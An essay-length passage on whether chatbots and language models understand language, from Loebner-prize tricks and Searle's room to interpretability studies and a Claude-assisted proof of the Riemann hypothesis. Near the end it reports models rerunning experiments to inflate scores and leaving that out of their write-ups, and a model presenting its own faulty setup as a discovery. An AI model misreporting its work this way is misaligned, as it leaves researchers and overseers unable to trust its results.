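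HeX first looked for keywords that had a stored reply it hadn't yet used. If there were none, it checked for typical trick questions, such as sums and nonsense words, for which Hutchens had written jokes. It could also generate semi-random text containing the judge's keywords or put the judge's words into one of hundreds of templates. If none of these worked, it accused the judge of bad grammar. Hutchens also had to simulate typing errors and pauses for thought, because the judges could see each message as it was typed.

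His account describes other entrants' tricks as well as his own:

| Trick | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing the subject | HeX sometimes raised a new topic, always one for which it had stored replies |
| Asking questions | Weintraub's program ended replies with questions such as "How does that make you feel?" |
| A persona that excuses errors | Thomas Whalen's program played a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so missed prime-time television |
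| Using up time | One program typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions |

These tricks take up a turn without revealing what the program can't do, which is useful in a short test. Suppose each trick has a 10% chance of making the judge suspicious. The program then has a 48% chance of escaping suspicion for seven exchanges and a 4% chance for thirty. A longer test also gives the judge time to return to an earlier answer and see whether the program contradicts it.

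The choice of judges matters too. In 1995 the organisers chose judges from the computer industry, mostly journalists, and let them talk about anything. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in previous years.

The persona trick still worked in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine at an event at the Royal Society in London. Judges could attribute his ignorance and odd English to his age and background. According to The American Conservative's *The Turing Test Gimmick*, a third of the thirty judges took Goostman for human after five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test.

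Cleverbot seemed to do even better. At a festival in Guwahati, India, in September 2011, people held short typed conversations with either Cleverbot or a person while an audience watched. From 1,334 votes, Cleverbot scored 59.3% human and the people scored 63.3%. These figures seem to be ratings of how human the conversations looked, so we can't conclude that 59.3% of the voters took Cleverbot for a person. The test also isn't very good at identifying real people, since they scored only 63.3%.

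Cleverbot had an advantage over HeX because its users had written its lines. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) reports an example from Carpenter. Some users say goodbye abruptly, so Cleverbot says goodbye abruptly to other users. Those users ask where it thinks it's going, so Cleverbot asks people the same thing when they try to leave.

### A machine with every conversation in it

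Cleverbot's log has no suitable reply for most of the conversations it might have. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose log has a suitable reply for every conversation it might have.

He started by improving the test. Human judges can be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or prejudiced against anything that sounds mechanical, so he left them out. On the view he wanted to refute, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The capacity must cover even remarks that nobody ever makes, so a machine can't qualify just by happening to be asked questions it can answer.

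Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block supposed that a huge team of programmers writes down all of them and keeps those in which one speaker's replies are always sensible. To give that speaker a consistent personality, they might use the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way for the rest of the hour.

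This is an extreme form of retrieval chatbot. It looks up the entire conversation so far, and the programmers have thrown out every conversation in which Aunt Bertha contradicts herself, so it would never behave like Jabberwacky's forgetful banker. But Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

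Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. That process can differ from the human one, and he says we should count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very different from ours. If programmers equip a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence is its own rather than theirs. He excludes the lookup machine because it only repeats what people worked out.

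*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, agrees that his machine isn't intelligent but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour, without appealing to its inner workings. A judge might, for instance, ask about this morning's news, which the programmers couldn't have foreseen. Block had already considered that example and answered that someone who had spent twenty-five years on a desert island wouldn't know the news either, but could still be intelligent.

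### How big the table would have to be

Block raised the objection that his machine would be too large to build. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used the machine's size to defend Turing's test. If no such table can exist, a machine that passes must be doing something else. English carries about five bits of information per word, which is roughly like choosing among 32 equally likely words each time. At 200 words a minute, that makes 16.7 bits a second. The longest conversation that a table could cover, in seconds, is therefore about

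$$t=\frac{\log_2(\text{number of bits the machine can store})}{16.7}$$

Because of the logarithm, extra storage hardly helps. To cover one more second, the table has to be about 100,000 times larger. These are the results from the calculations that accompany Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*:

| Machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As big as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across) | 36.6 seconds |
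| The same, in a universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |
| As big as the Earth, at the same density | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at the same density | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Even the first figure is too high, because a signal would take billions of years to cross the machine. When Shieber accounts for the speed of light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

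A language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. By the same formula, a table of conversations that size could cover about 2.4 seconds of talk. The model can talk sensibly for much longer on subjects its developers never anticipated, so it can't be a small version of Block's machine.

However, one good conversation proves little, because a machine with only one stored conversation could get through it if the judge happened to say the right things. Shieber therefore relies on repeated tests with unpredictable questions. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The chance that it does so for at least three-quarters of *k* sequences picked at random is less than e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. But real judges don't pick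 at random. Hutchens noticed that they tend to ask the same things, which a program can prepare for, so the argument works best with judges who ask unexpected questions.

Block could answer that none of this affects his argument, which is about what intelligence is, not which machines people can build. If a machine that isn't intelligent could pass in some possible world, then being intelligent and being able to pass are different things. Shieber concedes this. Block also pointed out that anyone who adds "without an enormous table" to the definition has accepted that the inner process matters. But Shieber argues that a conversation can give us information about that process. The two positions are compatible, and they are more convincing together. The process matters, and in the actual universe, talking to a machine is a good way to rule out one kind of process.

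Block also suggested that people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine might need only a fairly small table and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's to do as well as they do. HeX was built in roughly this way. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out such a mixture, because it assumes a separate stored reply for every conversation. To rule it out, we need a judge who keeps asking follow-up questions.

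### Searle's room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains a more famous objection to Turing's test. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching and arranging the symbols and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running those rules as a program does nothing more than he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

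Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's, though his room sounds like Block's machine. Block objects only to looking up stored replies, and allows that a machine with a richer process could be intelligent. Searle's rulebook can contain any program, including one that learns and reasons, and he holds that running a program is never enough for understanding. He would therefore say that a language model only manipulates symbols, even if it stored no conversations.

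The main reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, his notes and the symbols. Similarly, a person can understand English even though no single cell in their brain does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

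That answer is weaker than it looks, because a man who had memorised such a rulebook could discuss a Chinese novel in Chinese without being able to say in English what it was about. He might be wrong to report that there was no understanding of Chinese in him, since he could only report on what he knew in English. This doesn't prove that the system understands, only that we can't settle the matter by asking the man.

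### Language models take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known Turing test of language models. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) kept close to Turing's three-player design. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Some judges were students and others were paid participants recruited online. The researchers told some models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others got only brief instructions and no persona.

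| System | How often judges chose it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Judges would choose a perfect imitation as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 more often than that, so they found it more like a person than the actual people were. This can happen because judges compare both witnesses with their idea of a typical person, and real people, such as the Shakespeare expert in 1991, don't always match it.

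GPT-4.5 passed by any standard Turing suggested, and models have improved a great deal since. But ELIZA's result shows how easy his forecast was to meet. He expected judges to be right at most 70% of the time, and they were right only 77% of the time with ELIZA, a program from 1966.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%. The model was the same, so the persona can't have given it any more understanding, and much of the increase must come from how it wrote. Shy people give short answers, and slang hides the polished style that people associate with chatbots. Eugene Goostman had some of the same advantages, but GPT-4.5 could also answer questions that nobody had prepared it for.

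The conversations were also short, typically about eight messages, and many judges made small talk. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and argues that a machine can pass one kind of test and fail the other. The result can therefore depend on whether the judge is an ordinary person who is happy to chat or an AI expert who is looking for faults.

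A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, due to be settled by 2029, calls for a much harder test. Three judges each interview a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. Few of the Loebner tricks would work in this test. The judges could return to earlier answers, reveal a problem one piece at a time, as Laban and colleagues did with the snowballs, or see whether the witness gives in whenever they disagree with it.

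An expert might spot a machine by its tidy paragraphs or because it knows too much. That would show that it isn't a person, but not that it doesn't understand. Longer tests with better judges make a pass more impressive, but we learn no more from a failure unless we know what gave the machine away.

It would help if judges examined the machine on a subject instead of trying to find the person. Turing noted that examiners already use this version of the test, called *viva voce*, to find out whether somebody really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a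 winter's day.

A stored remark about sonnets might get the witness past the first question, but to answer the later ones the witness has to apply what it knows about metre, and about how people feel about winter, to suggestions the examiner has just made up. This wouldn't satisfy Searle, because his rulebook could in principle produce the same answers. But anyone who accepts such answers as evidence of understanding in human examinations should accept them here too, though only as evidence about the subject examined. The dinner guest who talked all evening to the expert on knots would quickly fail a viva on knots, but he might do very well in one on sonnets.

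## What other evidence bears on understanding?

Turing's examiner finds out whether a witness understands sonnets by asking questions. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a machine trained only on text can't learn what words mean, so we can know before asking it any questions that it doesn't understand.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

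Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely clever octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

A notices nothing while exchanging small talk with the octopus. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it can at best offer the kind of praise B gave before, which may well satisfy A. Finally A, chased by an angry bear, telegraphs to ask how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

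Bender and Koller need three premises to apply this story to language models. The first is that understanding a message means getting from the words to what the speaker wants to communicate. They call the observable marks or sounds of language its form, and they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, usually the speaker's intention. The second premise is that the training text contains only form. The third is that a learner can't discover from form alone how words relate to the world, however clever it is and however much it reads.

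Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, which produced nothing useful. Today's chatbots answer it sensibly, which suggests that the octopus fails partly because it has read so little. But the chatbots' success doesn't refute the argument, because their training text contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

### What a learner can get from text

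Critics most often attack the premise about form alone. Suppose A often mentions that it takes 30 minutes to walk from the spring to the hut, 40 from the hut to the beach, and 50 from the spring to the beach. If the paths are straight and A walks at a steady pace, the three places form a triangle with the right angle at the hut. With enough such remarks, the octopus could draw a map of the island and work out distances that A had never mentioned. It wouldn't know which way was north or what a beach looks like, but it would have learned something true about the island from form alone, because the island's layout affected what A wrote.

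A second reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view of language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). For example, nobody can point at a Tuesday, and knowing what "Tuesday" means is largely knowing that it comes after Monday, that every week has one, and what it means for a shop to be closed that day. The argument works less well for a word like "coconut", which names something people can see and touch, although a person blind from birth can know a great deal about colours, such as that navy is darker than sky blue.

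Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), rely on an older idea about how words connect to things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. A language model that learned the word from that community's texts might refer to elms in the same way. If so, its words are connected to the world, contrary to the octopus argument. But Putnam didn't understand much about elms, so this reply gives more support to the claim that a model's words refer than to the claim that the model understands them.

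Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and on the results of the models' own actions, such as whether a program the model wrote ran correctly. The premise that the training data contains only form no longer fits these models. Bender and Koller allowed that adding other data to text could teach a system meaning, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend.

### The parrot paper

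Bender published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021 with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper is about other dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices in text from the web. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage about why fluent output misleads readers. The passage describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning.

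This description combines a claim about copying with a claim about understanding, and the paper bases the claim about understanding on the octopus argument. The storage estimates and the searches for copied text have since made the claim about copying look wrong, unless the stitched sequences are very short. The claim about understanding doesn't depend on the one about copying, since a system could compose entirely new sentences and still not know what they were about.

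Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that chatbots "are also only manipulating linguistic form", as ELIZA did. Her main evidence is about the people who read the output. To make sense of a sentence, we ask what its author was trying to convey, given what we believe the author knows. We do this without thinking, so when a machine prints fluent text we imagine a mind that isn't there. She also argues that claims that models reason rest on scores on particular tests, and that the testers may be mistaking a model of which words tend to follow which for reasoning.

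Weizenbaum's users show that she is right about readers, which is a good reason not to trust the impression a conversation makes. But readers also imagine a mind behind letters from friends, where there is one, so we can't use this habit to tell whether a given text has a mind behind it. To answer her, we need evidence that doesn't depend on a reader's willingness to imagine a mind.

We also need to know which kind of understanding the evidence is supposed to show, because people use "understand" for at least three things: an ability, an internal model of the subject, and a conscious grasp of it. A woman who understands the London Underground can get from any station to any other, even when a line is closed. She can probably do this because she has something like a map in her head and uses it to work out routes. She may also have the conscious experience of seeing how it all fits together.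 A commuter who has memorised two routes has a little of the ability and no map. A journey-planning app has the ability and a map, but hardly anybody thinks it has the experience.

### A board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for an internal model in Othello-GPT, a small network they trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

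The network was trained to predict the next move using only such lists, from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was represented by an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or which squares were next to each other. After training, the network's top choice broke the rules about once in 10,000 moves. To check that it wasn't just repeating memorized games, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still made almost no illegal moves.

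They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white from Othello-GPT's internal numbers partway through a game. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time with an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so most of the information about the board came from Othello-GPT's training.

This is only a correlation. The network might contain information about the board that has no effect on its choice of moves, or the probe, rather than the network, might be computing the board from traces of the move list. Similar doubts apply to a 2023 experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes on the internal states of Llama 2 to estimate the latitude and longitude of places.

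Intervening on a network can settle more than probing it. If we suspect that a thermometer in the hall controls the heating, we can hold an ice cube against it and see whether the boiler comes on. Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's internal numbers just enough that the probe's output showed one disc with its colour switched. If the network used the board to choose moves, it should then predict moves that were legal on the altered board rather than the one implied by the move list.

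With the intervention, the network's predictions were wrong about an average of 0.12 squares on the altered board, compared with 2.7 without it. The change also worked for arrangements of discs that no legal game can produce, and which therefore can't have appeared in its training. The changes produced the right answers for a different board, rather than the random mistakes a random disturbance would have caused, which is hard to explain unless the internal numbers represented the board.

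Othello is a favourable case because its rules are simple and complete, and a network that has worked out the board has all it needs to determine which moves are legal. Real subjects are messier, and a network may do well with a defective model of one. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns and found routes between new pairs of places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it included streets that don't and couldn't exist, and when they forced the networks to make detours, many of the routes failed. The networks had learned more than a set of memorised routes but less than an accurate map.

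### Choosing the rhyme first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic intervened on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model's internal numbers are hard to interpret individually because each takes part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that imitated the model's calculations using many more components, with only a few active at once. Many of the components corresponded to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers traced which components affected which others in producing an answer, then altered the corresponding patterns in the original model.

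The model had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green" and made sense, though it no longer rhymed.

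A program that produces one word at a time can still select a later word first, then choose the words that lead up to it. The old picture of chatbots as parrots, in which each word is just the one that usually follows the last few, doesn't describe this behavior.

In another test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace showed a step in between, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, which the model would not have needed if it had simply stored the whole answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

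The same work gives a reason to be cautious about a model's account of how it thinks. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of components to estimate the rough size of the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. It seems to have imitated this explanation, even though it had calculated the answer.

The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these are the clear cases. We can't infer that a model has an equally tidy mechanism for every question it answers, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a language model can't have one.

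### Right definitions, wrong examples

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa, reported less favorable results in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to pick out examples, produce new ones, or edit a text so that it became an example.

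GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they didn't.

The models got about 28% of the questions wrong when picking out examples. The researchers reported this as a 55% failure rate because guessing would be right half the time, so they doubled the error rate to make pure guessing score 100%. The other two tasks had failure rates of 40% on the same measure. These are still poor results for concepts that the models had just defined.

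Mancoridis and colleagues question whether examinations designed for people can show that a model understands a concept. A teacher can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and someone who answers those questions correctly has usually avoided all of them. If models misunderstand things in different ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. This weakens the case for Turing's viva, in which a machine gets credit for answers that would earn a student credit. An examiner needs to ask a machine to apply the concept in many more cases, including stranger ones, before drawing the same conclusion.

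People also recite definitions that they can't apply, which is what Turing meant by learning "parrot fashion". The seven models are now well out of date. Newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes, but there is still a similar gap between their performance on clear questions and on open-ended work.

The research group Epoch AI measures this gap by giving models its staff's work and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A researcher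 who understood the experiment well would have suspected the set-up.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of originality in which researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting earlier methods it knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper, so a lack of new ideas can't fully explain its failure.

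Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their results. A model that calls its own reruns "fishing" understands how chance affects an experiment. Its fault was to do the reruns anyway and then barely mention them in its write-up or leave them out. Bad research can come from poor understanding, poor execution or aiming at the wrong thing, and we can't tell which from a score alone.

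### A proof that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859. Roughly, it implies that a smooth formula for the number of primes up to any number *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*.

Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude can't have copied one from its training text. It used many published results, as any mathematician would, but no existing text combined them in this way.

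Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Several checking programs, written independently in different languages, had accepted the proof. The communities also confirmed that it proves the right statement. Experts had vetted the formal statement because Lean can't check whether it matches what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis".

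This evidence meets Bender's objection about generous readers better than any conversation could. A person may read sense into a vague reply, but a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by formal rules. The checker only manipulates symbols, much like Searle in his room, so correct symbol manipulation doesn't require understanding. But finding a proof, as Alpöge and Claude did, is far harder than checking one.

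They could not have done it by trying steps blindly. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model's proposal for each is right one time in twenty. If the model has to write the whole proof without feedback, its chance of success is 1 in 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰¹. If a checker responds after each step, the model needs about twenty attempts per step, or 20,000 altogether, which a computer can easily manage. Much of the power of AI in mathematics comes from this kind of feedback. But the checker only reports whether a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help complete the proof, so somebody or something still has to judge which are worth taking.

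Alpöge supplied part of that judgement. He chose the problem, had already worked out two ideas in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the hypothesis itself. By his account, Claude then went well beyond him and made choices that astonished him. We can't measure how much each contributed, because there was no second run without Alpöge. The proof is very strong evidence that the two together have mathematical ability, and good evidence that Claude itself does.

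The proof doesn't show that learning from text alone is enough for understanding, because models like Claude no longer learn mathematics only by imitating text. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A model trained this way has learned partly from success and failure, unlike the octopus or the stochastic parrot. Even if Claude understands some mathematics, Bender and Koller could still be right about systems trained on form alone.

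Mathematics also suits the view that meaning lies in relations, because prime numbers are not physical objects that anyone could observe. Someone who knows how the statements about primes follow from each other arguably knows all there is to know about them, which isn't true of physical things such as bears. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in subjects without exact rules and checkable answers. The same generation of models could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still misread a small experiment.

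It is harder to say who understood the proof when it came out. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein has been preparing a readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of several AI models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

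Mathematicians usually want a proof to help them understand why the result is true, as well as make them certain of it. They show this understanding by explaining the main idea briefly, identifying the essential steps and using the method elsewhere. Claude could be tested on all three. Good answers would be evidence of an internal model of the proof, and interventions like those on Othello-GPT would be better evidence. We can't learn from the Lean files alone what was going on inside Claude when it wrote them.

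### Conscious grasp

None of these results is much evidence about whether a model experiences anything when it solves a problem. Even in people, ability and internal models can exist without experience. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they see nothing on one side, yet when asked to guess, they point to objects there far more accurately than they would by chance. Their hands are guided by information in their brains about objects they are not aware of seeing.

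We find out about such cases in people by asking them. We can't rely on a chatbot's answers in the same way, because its training text is full of people describing what it is like to see a point or get a joke, and it would produce such descriptions whether or not it had the experience. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a denial is no better as evidence than a claim.

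Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to check at least some of a language model's reports about itself in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best-performing models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Nothing in the conversation indicated the concept, so a correct answer had to depend on the altered state. This is evidence that the model has a limited ability to report on its own workings, but not that it has experiences, since a phone can also report that its battery is low.
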